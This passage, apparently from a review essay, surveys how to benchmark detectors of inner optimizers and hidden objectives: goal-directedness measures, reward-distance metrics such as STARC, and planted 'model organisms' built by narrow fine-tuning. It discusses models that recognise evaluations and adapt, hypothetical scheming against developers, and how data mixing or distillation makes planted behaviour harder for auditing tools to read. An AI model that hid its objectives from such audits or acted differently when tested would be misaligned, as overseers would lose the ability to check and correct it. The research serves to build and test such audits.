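It is reassuring that the scores fall as behaviour becomes more random. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is a problem for anyone who wants to recover a target, because a different utility function predicted the policy much better than did the reward it was built to pursue. One plausible reason is that the model policies make fewer mistakes where mistakes do more harm, whereas the tested policies erred equally often beside the cliff and far from it.

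The other experiment used optimal policies and widened the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit because more policies do well at it, so the score for the true reward mostly falls. The score for the best-fitting function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, which looks like strong pursuit of those squares alone. If a benchmark had planted a goal of four squares, a detector based on the best-fitting function would probably identify a narrower one. The first row also shows that the search is imperfect. If the neural network can represent the true reward, the best function found should score at least as high, but training may miss the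 best function, so MacDermott and colleagues call the result a lower bound.

They acknowledge other limits. The result depends heavily on the chosen variables, and if the class of utility functions is flexible enough, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Scoring a language model against the text it writes would therefore reveal little. The measure also describes behaviour only in the situations tested, so it may not distinguish a goal from a proxy that coincides with it there. They suggest that methods based on a network's internals might do better on both counts but are still at an early stage.

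### Judging an agent by its own map

An agent that plans well can look aimless if its internal map is wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an agent's moves with its internal map as well as with the real one. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open floors to mazes.

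The model played worse on larger and more cluttered grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But it also moved towards objects that only resembled goals. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key.

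Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small nonlinear probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified 39.1%. The reconstructed maps often marked several squares near the true position as the goal or the agent.

Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each reconstructed map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, against about 87% on the real grid. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed map. They take this as a sign that many of the failures came from the model's imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

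The 57.9% figure is weaker evidence the more often a wrong move would also be optimal on a map with random errors of the same size. That could be often, since two of the four moves are optimal from most squares of an open grid. There is also little evidence that the model uses the map the probe finds. Replacing activations at the probed positions in a single layer had no effect on its moves. Replacements affected its moves only when made in all layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or came just before the answer.

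The model also received its goal in the prompt, and nobody knows whether it contains an inner optimizer. A planted network would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could damage the compiled door planner so that it registers the door at the wrong end, then check whether a probe recovers the false map and whether the planner's moves are optimal for that map. The lookup table would pass the same test after the same damage, so moves that fit an internal map are not enough to identify a planner either.

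### The argument that goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that these difficulties are therefore not technical faults that a better formula could fix.

A behavioural measure needs a model of the situation that lists the variables, specifies which ones are decisions and defines a set of possible goals. A different model gives a different score, and the system itself doesn't determine which model is right. Goals also have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese before nightfall. A test can separate two of these descriptions, but someone can always add another condition that it doesn't cover. Dennett's view, on which MEG rests, allows several descriptions to be equally good if they predict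 equally well. The score describes how well a system fits a modelling framework, and anyone who justifies the measure by Dennett's view cannot also claim that it reveals a hidden property of the system.

Looking inside the system may not help. Two systems may pursue the same goal through completely different internal processes, so there may be no common pattern for a probe to learn. A goal may also depend partly on the system's surroundings. For example, a mouse might be aware only of searching for something yellow, yet count as searching for cheese because the yellow thing in its world is cheese.

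This is a serious argument, and the concessions Kenton, MacDermott and their colleagues make about the choice of variables support it. The accompanying experiment is weaker. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then used probes to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Both linear and nonlinear probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. But running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned, so the information was very likely in the weights in a form the probes could not use.

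A planted network offers a partial reply, because which program it runs is a matter of fact. Observers who disagree about whether to call the compiled door planner an "agent" must still agree that its first table marks an end with only a door as "goal" and that its later layers compare the two neighbouring cells. These facts also make some models of the situation better than others. A model with separate variables for the goal label, the cell values and the comparison matches steps that the network carries out.

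The reply has limited scope. The program fixes what the network does with five kinds of token, but not whether the door token stands for doors, exits or pictures of doors. Nor does it determine whether comparing values in a table counts as pursuing a goal, so a benchmark's designers have to choose a definition and state it. The reply is also strongest for networks with compiled weights. In a semi-synthetic network the program is a well-tested hypothesis, and in an ordinary trained network there is no program to consult. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept all this, since they do not reject such measures outright and mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures where those assumptions fit.

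### The missing experiment

None of these four studies tested its method on a network with a planted optimizer. Kenton and colleagues worked through examples on paper, MacDermott and colleagues scored grid policies that were not neural networks, and Arghal and colleagues studied a model that received its goal in the prompt. Rajcic and Søgaard came closest, because they knew what each network had been trained to do, but their networks were classifiers. Two limited preprint searches in October 2026 found no report of anyone scoring a planted network with MEG.

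The corridor networks are small enough that an experimenter could run the experiment exactly. It would include the door planner, the coin planner, the lookup table and the reflex, in corridors where the door and the coin move independently. The experimenter would choose the variables, the mechanisms and the threshold for a positive verdict in advance. A method that uses only behaviour is already certain to be wrong about either the door planner or its lookup table.

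The open question is whether the same definitions work better when their variables are parts of the network. Swapping what the compiled planner's left-reading and right-reading attention heads fetch in the last block swaps the predicted results of moving left and right, so the planner should reverse every move. If both heads read the same neighbour, the two moves have the same predicted result, and the planner should stop responding to the door's location. These edits apply the idea of Kenton and colleagues to the consequences that the network computes, instead of those in the outside world. The lookup table has no component that represents the result of a step, so no equivalent edit is possible.

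The experimenter knows which heads to edit only because the program labels them. In an unfamiliar network, a detector would first have to find the components that represent consequences, and it could easily misclassify ordinary damage from an edit as a change in the consequences the network predicts.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to develop an internal version of MEG, whose utility functions would take a network's hidden states as input. Tests on planted networks would expose one likely problem with it. The last hidden state usually contains the chosen move, and any deterministic policy can look maximally goal-directed towards its own moves. The lookup table could therefore score as high as the planner unless the experimenter excluded the layers where the network has already chosen its move.

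## When a recovered objective counts as correct

A detector that finds a planner also has to report the planner's objective, and the experimenter has to judge whether that report is correct. Comparing the reported reward with the planted one number by number would often give the wrong verdict. Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a correct report can contain different numbers from the planted reward. Two rewards can also agree on every step of training and lead to opposite moves later, so a report that matches the planted reward throughout training can still be wrong.

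### Rewards that lead to the same moves

In the corridor with the door in cell 5, suppose the experimenter gives cell 3 a "potential" of 1 and every other cell a potential of 0. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, then changes the reward for each move from cell s to cell s′:

$$R'(s,s')=R(s,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here Φ is the potential, which must be 0 in states where an episode ends, and γ is the discount factor, 0.9. The reward is now 0.9 for moving into cell 3 and −1 for moving out of it, and it is still 1 for entering the door.

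| Reward | Value of stepping left from cell 3 | Value of stepping right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Shaped | −0.271 | −0.1 |

Both values fall by 1, so the agent still steps right. In cells 2 and 4 the action values do not change, because the 0.9 for entering cell 3 cancels the penalty for leaving it one step later, which is also 0.9 after discounting. Read literally, the shaped reward describes an agent for which reaching the middle of the corridor is worth almost as much as reaching the door. But a detector that reported this reward would still have described the door planner correctly.

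Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a general framework for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a source of evidence as a function that turns a reward into data. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them, so the evidence fixes the reward only up to a class of transformations. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards consistent with the data give the same result.

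The table applies their results to the door planner. The first example in the table assumes a slippery corridor, where 10% of steps take the agent the wrong way.

| What the detector observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | Moving reward between the possible outcomes of one move without changing the average | A step right from cell 4 pays 9 if the agent slips and 0 if it reaches the door |
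| Exact move probabilities of a planner with a known level of noise | The same changes, and potential shaping | A potential of 1 in cell 3 |
| The best moves in every cell | Any change that keeps the same moves best | An extra 0.5 for a coin in cell 1 |
| Recorded runs of a perfect planner from cell 3 | The same changes, and many that affect only cells the planner never enters | An extra 0.95 for a coin in cell 1 |

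A coin worth 0.5 changes no moves, because even in cell 2 the door is worth 0.81. An agent in cell 2 would go for a coin worth 0.95. But from cell 3 the coin is worth only 0.855 and the door is worth 0.9, so a run that starts there never reaches cell 2.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour.) It proves that, for a certain class of noisy planners in a fixed environment, behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on moves the planner never makes. The reward that *IR³* recovers from a language model has a related ambiguity, because adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't affect the fit. An auditor can therefore use this reward to compare two answers to the same prompt, but not answers to different prompts.

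### Agreement that ends with training

The coin reward is the opposite case. As the first section showed, it matches the door reward on every move in the training corridor but rewards the opposite moves at test. A benchmark that compared rewards only on training data would give a perfect score to a detector that reported the wrong target.

Changing how moves work can have a similar effect. The reward that gave 9 for slipping produced the right action values while the floor was slippery, but once someone repairs the floor, it gives nothing for reaching the door. Skalse and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of the action values in one environment leaves the reward essentially unconstrained for any move whose outcomes differ in another environment. The proof depends on letting the reward for a move vary with where the agent lands.

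Observing an agent in several environments helps to identify its objective. In a corridor of ten cells with the door in cell 10, an agent in cell 2 is eight steps from the door, so reaching it is worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. An agent that also values the coin at 0.5 would turn back to cell 1, so the longer corridor reveals a second goal that the shorter one did not. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that behaviour from sufficiently different environments can guarantee that the recovered reward transfers to new ones, even if the behaviour does not identify the reward completely.

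### Distances that ignore harmless differences

A suitable measure of distance between rewards should be zero when they differ only in harmless ways. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this calls for a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different objects. The main proposals follow three steps:

1. **Canonicalise:** replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it harmlessly.
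2. **Normalise:** divide the result by its size, so that doubling every reward makes no difference.
3. **Measure:** compute the distance between the two results.

Gleave and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC). It removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

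where a is the action taken, and S, S′ and A are randomly drawn states and actions. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. In experiments, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* found that a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well policies trained on it performed, even in unseen environments.

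EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so its average includes impossible moves, such as a jump from cell 2 to cell 5. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may be inaccurate on moves outside its training data. Its alternative, DARD, takes account of the moves the environment allows, but impossible moves can still affect the result. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows this with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle. Two rewards are zero for every possible move and differ only for impossible ones. Neither gives an agent a reason to prefer any action, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

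Their own family of measures, STARC (standardised reward comparison), removes both potential shaping and the transfer of reward between outcomes of the same move. One way to canonicalise a reward is

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where S′ is now drawn from the actual outcomes of action a, and V^π gives the values for any fixed policy π. If π is "always step right", the values for the door reward are the familiar 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Every step right gets the canonical reward 0, and the steps left from cells 2, 3 and 4 get −0.81, −0.171 and −0.19. The shaped reward gives exactly the same numbers. The coin reward at test gives 1, 0 and 0 for the steps left. Dividing each list by its length and taking the straight-line distance gives 1.98, where 2 is the maximum.

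| Reported reward | Distance from door reward in training | Distance at test | Best moves at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the door, with a potential of 1 in cell 3 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 2 for the door | 0 | 0 | same |
| 1 for the door and 0.5 for the coin | 0 | 0.38 | same |
| 1 for the coin | 0 | 1.98 | opposite |

The third row shows that STARC is stricter than a comparison of best moves. Its distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way, including the bad ones. This strictness is useful here because it reveals the interest in the coin without a longer corridor.

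### What a small distance guarantees

The main argument for STARC is that it limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Suppose R₁ is the true reward, R₂ is the reported one, and policy π₂ scores at least as well as π₁ under R₂. Then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\ \le\ U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

where J₁ is a policy's expected discounted reward under R₁, d is the distance, and U is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. The left side is the regret, the true reward lost by moving from π₁ to π₂. The term in brackets is the gap between the best and worst possible results, so the bound concerns the share of the attainable reward that an agent could lose.

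Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any two rewards, some pair of policies has a regret of at least another positive constant times the same product. A large distance therefore means that the two rewards disagree substantially about some policies. Any other pseudometric with both kinds of bound agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

EPIC also has an upper bound, and unlike STARC's, it holds when the environment changes. But it depends on the numerical size of the true reward, not on the gap between the best and worst results. With a potential of 1,000 in cell 3, the corridor's rewards become very large, although the gap for an agent starting there remains 0.9. The bound would then allow the agent to lose the full 0.9 even at a small EPIC distance. EPIC has no lower bound, because some pairs of rewards are a positive EPIC distance apart even though they rank all policies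 identically in every environment.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC measure, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. These correlations also depended on the methods of normalising and measuring. A different choice raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while one variant of EPIC had a correlation of 0.052.

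Distances estimated from samples also need a reference point. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it at 0.90, although the actual distance is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The three rewards were ranked correctly, but a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected the shaped copy, which is a perfect answer.

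STARC also depends on the discount, since shaping is harmless only at the discount the experimenter used to compute it. With a potential of 10 in cell 3 and a discount of 0.9, entering cell 3 adds 9 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9, so the two cancel as before. A planner with a discount of 0.8 would count the later loss as 8 and gain 1 from each visit, so it would step in and out of cell 3 forever instead of entering the door.

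### A wrong assumption about the planner

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into moves. The compiled planner, for example, cannot find a door more than three steps away. Suppose the door is farther than that to its right in a long corridor, so it assigns equal values to left and right and happens to step left. An observer who assumed unlimited planning would wrongly conclude that the planner's objective does not reward reaching the door.

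The regression example had the same ambiguity, because the inferred objective depended on whether the network took one gradient step or solved the problem fully. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of the agent led to large errors in the inferred reward, though better models reduced them. Learning the planner and the reward together from the same behaviour does not solve the problem. The paper also cites proofs by Armstrong and Mindermann that this approach always allows degenerate solutions if the learning method favours simple explanations. In the corridor, for example, "always steps right and has no goal" is simpler than "plans a route to the door".

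Most work in this area assumes that each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines agents that divide a reward by 1 + t after a delay of t steps. One such agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise for −16 and then enjoy the benefits for 30, or go home at any point for 0. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. After that, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home instead.

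An observer who assumed ordinary discounting would have to conclude that some part of this pointless trip was rewarding. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents with unusual discounting, behaviour generally does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy. They count ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps as a form of discounting, so the result is relevant to networks with limited depth.

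A network may also behave differently during a test than it does elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees fail when an agent can recognise an evaluation and adapt to it. A compiled planner cannot do this unless someone writes in that ability, but a language model with a planted goal might be able to.

### Goals, policies and world models

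An agent's moves depend on its goal and on its world model, which predicts what each action will do. Suppose two networks move through corridors that each have a door at one end. The first network aims for the door and has a correct model of its controls. The second aims for the other end, but its model has left and right swapped. Both make the same move from every inner cell, so an investigator who sees only the moves must know either the goal or the model to infer the other.

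Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe this as a relation between environment, goal and policy, where any two can help determine the third. They recover the environment from a policy that accepts many different goals. Their algorithm repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's first action indicates which one it is more likely to achieve. If the agent can handle sequences of up to n subgoals, and its success rate is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in an estimated transition probability P is at most

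$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a perfect agent, n = 51 and an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that can pursue only immediate goals may contain no information about the transition probabilities.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from action values, which contain more information than moves. In the one-door corridor, stepping right from cell 3 is worth 0.9. Only a move to cell 4 would produce that value, so an investigator who knows the reward and the values can work out where the step leads. With doors at both ends, moves to cells 2 and 4 are both worth 0.9, so the investigator can no longer tell which cell each step leads to. Letcher and colleagues prove that one goal is enough to work this out for almost all rewards in finite environments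 without randomness. When outcomes are random, their general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states.

In practice, far fewer goals can be enough. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated arm to four positions, then extracted an accurate world model from the agents' rather inaccurate values. Policies trained inside that model did almost as well as possible on goals the agents had never pursued, such as reaching a certain speed.

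Neither method shows that a network plans. Richens and colleagues say their proof establishes that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A recovered world model may also reveal little about the goal. In another of Letcher and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach positions and one trained to reach speeds contained almost identical world models.

These methods also recover different things. The main result of Richens and colleagues concerns the true environment, although a variant recovers the agent's own model if the agent behaves consistently enough with that model. To infer an inner objective, an investigator needs the agent's own model, including its mistakes. An investigator who instead used the correct model of the controls would report that the network with swapped controls was aiming for the door.

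### A scoring rule for planted objectives

A planted network makes scoring easier because the experimenter knows the planner, its model of the controls and the reward. Before running a detector, the experimenter should record the discount, the planning depth, the distance formula and the corridors to be used. They should also list any rewards that fit the network equally well. For instance, the compiled door planner stores only the order of its values, so a reward of 2 with a discount of 0.8 is as correct as the planted combination.

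The score for a reported objective then has three parts:

- **Distance in training:** the STARC distance between the reported and planted rewards in the training corridor.
- **Distance after a shift:** the same distance in corridors where the door and the coin are apart, where one of them is missing, where the route is longer or where steps sometimes fail.
- **Predicted edits:** how often the agent moves as the detector predicts after the experimenter edits the component that supposedly holds the objective. Edits of equal size to other components provide a baseline.

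If a detector reported "coin" as the door planner's objective, that report would score perfectly in training and badly after the shift. A detector could also infer the right reward from behaviour alone, without finding where the network stores it, and editing the network tests for this. One such test edits the reward map of a value iteration network. Another makes both ends of the corridor count as goals in a compiled planner. The network with swapped controls should then make the opposite moves to the door planner from cells 2 and 4.

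The door reward also fits the lookup-table control's behaviour perfectly in every one-door corridor, but a detector that reports a planner with that reward in the control has still raised a false alarm. The experimenter should therefore score the verdict on whether a planner is present separately from the reward distance, so that a small distance can't offset a wrong verdict.

For networks too large for exact calculation, the experimenter should also estimate the distance from the planted reward to a shaped copy of it and to its opposite. These estimates show how a perfect answer and a completely wrong one would score with the same sampling noise. The experimenter should report the three parts separately because they point to different errors. For example, if the edits work as predicted but the distances are large, the detector may have found the right component but assumed the wrong discount.

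## Whether planted optimizers resemble the ones training would produce

A detector could score perfectly on every planted network and still fail on networks that acquire their optimizers in ordinary training, which are the ones people worry about. Nobody has an undisputed example of such a network, so it is hard to tell how well a detector's score on planted networks predicts its performance on these.

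Planted networks are useful partly because they are simple. The compiled door planner has a clean search, an explicit target and separate coordinates for every variable. If a detector can't find this optimizer, there is little reason to trust it on a network where these parts are harder to identify. The test can therefore rule out detectors even if no optimizer produced by training resembles the door planner. When a detector is wrong, the experimenter can also look up which component it misidentified.

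A critic could still object that researchers would not only discard the detectors that fail the benchmark but also adjust the others until they score well. This could favour detectors that find separate modules, whereas ordinary training may spread an optimizer over many components that also do other work. Training may also mix the optimizer with heuristics that sometimes override it, as the late layers of Leela's network override correct look-ahead. The optimizer's target may exist only as a tendency, like the Sokoban network's bias towards short routes. A language model could also search in its written reasoning, proposing an option in one sentence and judging it several sentences later, so that no single pass through the network contains a search.

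Both sides can agree to reject a detector that fails on the door planner. They disagree about how strongly a pass suggests that a detector would work on optimizers produced by training, and about whether scores on planted networks show which of two passing detectors is better.

### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

The best evidence that planting leaves unrealistic clues comes from language models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow topics. The models came from several families and had 1 to 32 billion weights.

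Twenty of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six had been trained to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and this training also makes a model misbehave more generally. Another six played a guessing game in which they kept a word secret and gave hints about it. The last had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

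The method compares each model with its original:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all passages.
3. Translate each average difference into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and see which tokens the model predicts.
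4. Add a scaled copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests.

In symbols, the average difference at token j is

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big)$$

where x runs over the passages and h stands for the activations. If fine-tuning affected a model only when its special topic came up, these averages should contain no clue to that topic. In fact, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to it, depending on the model. When the researchers added the difference to the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about cat coffee.

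Minder and colleagues measured how useful such clues are by giving them to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send prompts to both models. Another language model graded the investigator's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. In most cases, a grade of 2 required only the rough topic, while a grade of 4 required more specific details.

| What the investigator had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
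|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The investigator learned more from activations on unrelated text than from 50 chances to question the model. However, it usually recovered only a topic, not a full description. Prompting alone worked well on the guessing-game models, whose outputs openly reveal their training.

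Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace of this kind. It also didn't mask the traces of narrow training. The investigator did about as well when the researchers compared ten fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's activations. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, as one would expect if the constant signal interferes with predicting other text. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they got slightly worse, but replacing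 activations in other directions worsened them by a similar amount.

A benchmark for inner optimizers could easily have the same flaw. Suppose an experimenter tried to plant a door goal by fine-tuning a language model on documents about an assistant that seeks doors. The model might then represent doors in every context, and a detector could report "door" from those representations alone, even if the training had produced no planner.

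Alex Cloud and Stewy Slocum had raised the concern earlier in *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025). Slocum had wanted to build test cases for audits, but his models brought up their false facts in barely related conversations, which made them too easy to audit. Cloud and Slocum also suspect that narrowly trained behaviour is more fragile than behaviour from conventional training. They still see some reasons to keep using such models. Results can carry over when researchers understand a phenomenon well, and some companies' customers do fine-tune models narrowly and deploy them. A future model that schemes against its developers might also think about scheming in unrelated contexts. If so, the constant trace would be realistic, but there is no evidence yet that this would happen.

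### Whether mixing in other data helps

Minder and colleagues reduce these traces by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. They kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web passages. Even 4,000 passages weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of passages and documents, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many passages as documents, adding the activation difference to a model barely changed how closely its answers resembled the documents.

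Mixing in unrelated data also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was worst in Llama 3.2 1B, where even the smallest addition removed the trace but weakened the belief. Using fewer documents had a similar drawback. In models trained on bad advice, mixing in ordinary chat reduced the traces without eliminating them, and the models still misbehaved. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model keeps the planted property.

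Later work casts doubt on mixing in unrelated data as a general solution, since it may hide a planted property from some tools and not from others. *The Model Organism Lottery* planted false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. It then tested the effect of mixing on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With equal amounts of planted and unrelated data, mixing clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. But a tool closer to Minder and colleagues' word translation tended to find less in the mixed models.

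Other changes more consistently made the models harder to read. One was to build the planted behaviour into the original model's preference training, a stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers, instead of adding it afterwards. Another was distillation, in which a fresh model of a different family learned the behaviour from a planted model's answers. Oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of cases for distilled models and 41.1% for directly trained ones, possibly because the fresh model is trained on ordinary-looking answers and never on the artificial training data.

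*How to train your model organism* recommends against mixing in chat data unless there is a specific need for it. The models in this study had learned biases in medical reasoning. Their activations contained almost no readable trace to begin with, while mixing made their written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. The study suggests averaging the weights instead:

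$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

In one model with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, but at 0.6 and below it became too rare to count as planted. Averaging also restored medical accuracy and made the reasoning look more natural.

The same study casts doubt on the assumption that planted models are always the easy cases. It re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that one activation-reading tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Among the medical models, the tool revealed more in race-biased models that had kept more medical accuracy, but less in gender-biased models that had kept more chat quality. A tool can therefore fail on a planted model because the training damaged the model. This weakens the argument that such a failure disqualifies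 a detector, at least for fine-tuned models. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a compiled planner, which has no general abilities to damage.

Researchers still test new tools on the same kinds of models. *Diff Mining* extracts words such as "kitten" and "furry" from the cat-loving model, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses ten models of the same four types. These tools may be good, but their scores partly measure how strong the traces are.

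Artifacts can also come from the test itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that learned to produce a marker. On one benchmark, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the marker with a score of 0.973, where 1 is perfect, so a detector could do very well there by reading only the first word. It is worth checking for such artifacts even when the planted behaviour looks right. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models were inventing messages from the user because of a bug in the training data, and had to retrain them.

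### Looking for the objective in a trained agent

A researcher tried to avoid planting by isolating the objective of a small, trained reinforcement learning agent. The method started from a high-level structure the agent might contain, an objective, instead of building up an explanation from individual components. It was to train the agent on one reward, A, and then on another, B. Training on A would teach the agent how its environment works, and training on B would then mainly change what it pursues. The difference between the weights after each stage should therefore show where the objective is.

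To test this, the researcher reversed the change:

$$W^*=W_A-(W_B-W_A)$$

If the difference encoded the new objective, the reversed agent might try to minimise reward B. The reversal also damages other abilities, so the researcher briefly retrained the agent on A before looking for this tendency, and saw no sign of it.

The researcher concluded that the method was wrong to assume that the agent works out its behaviour afresh from its knowledge and its objective, because training can change behaviour directly. The second round of training may also have changed how the agent represents its environment. Even if some of the weight change did concern the objective, reversing it would not necessarily produce the opposite objective. One suggested improvement was to train copies of the agent on many unrelated rewards and average the changes, in the hope that everything except the objective would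 cancel out.

The researcher also regretted not first defining what counts as an objective. An agent might store a pointer to something in its environment, such as a reward signal, or it might only have a collection of habits triggered by different situations. In the second case, there would be no single objective to isolate.

Each side of the dispute could find support in the compiled corridor planners. If the door planner is treated as the agent after the first round of training and the coin planner as the agent after the second, subtracting their weights would leave only the two table entries that store the target, so this method would locate the objective perfectly. A critic could fairly object that this success would not be evidence about trained agents. But the reversal would fail even on these planners. It would exaggerate the door planner's existing labels without making it avoid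 coins, because its tables have no label for a cell to avoid. A defender could reply that testing on a planted network would have exposed this mistake in minutes.

### What each kind of planting keeps realistic

Asking whether planted networks are realistic is too coarse, since each method keeps some features of ordinary training and gives up others.

| Method | Weights | Training process | Task | Scale | Relation between goal and planner |
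|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Artificial | None | Toy | Tiny | Separate by design |
| Semi-synthetic network | Fairly natural | Trained to match a program | Toy | Tiny | Set by the program |
| Value iteration network | Natural | Ordinary, but with a built-in planner | Mazes | Small | Partly mixed, since the reward map can also encode walls |
| Regression transformer | Natural | Ordinary | Artificial sequences | Small | The error shapes each update but need not be stored |
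| Agent with a proxy goal | Natural | Ordinary, on restricted levels | Simple games | Small | Unknown |
| Fine-tuned language model | Natural, but often with traces | Ordinary, then narrow | Conversation | Up to 70 billion weights | Unknown, and may lack a planner |
| Sokoban network | Natural | Ordinary | Puzzle | Small | Mixed, since the search itself favours short routes |

Roughly, the more realistic a network is, the less certain its ground truth. The fine-tuned language models have by far the most realistic scale and task, but nobody knows whether they contain planners. None of the methods covers a planner that searches across many steps of written text.

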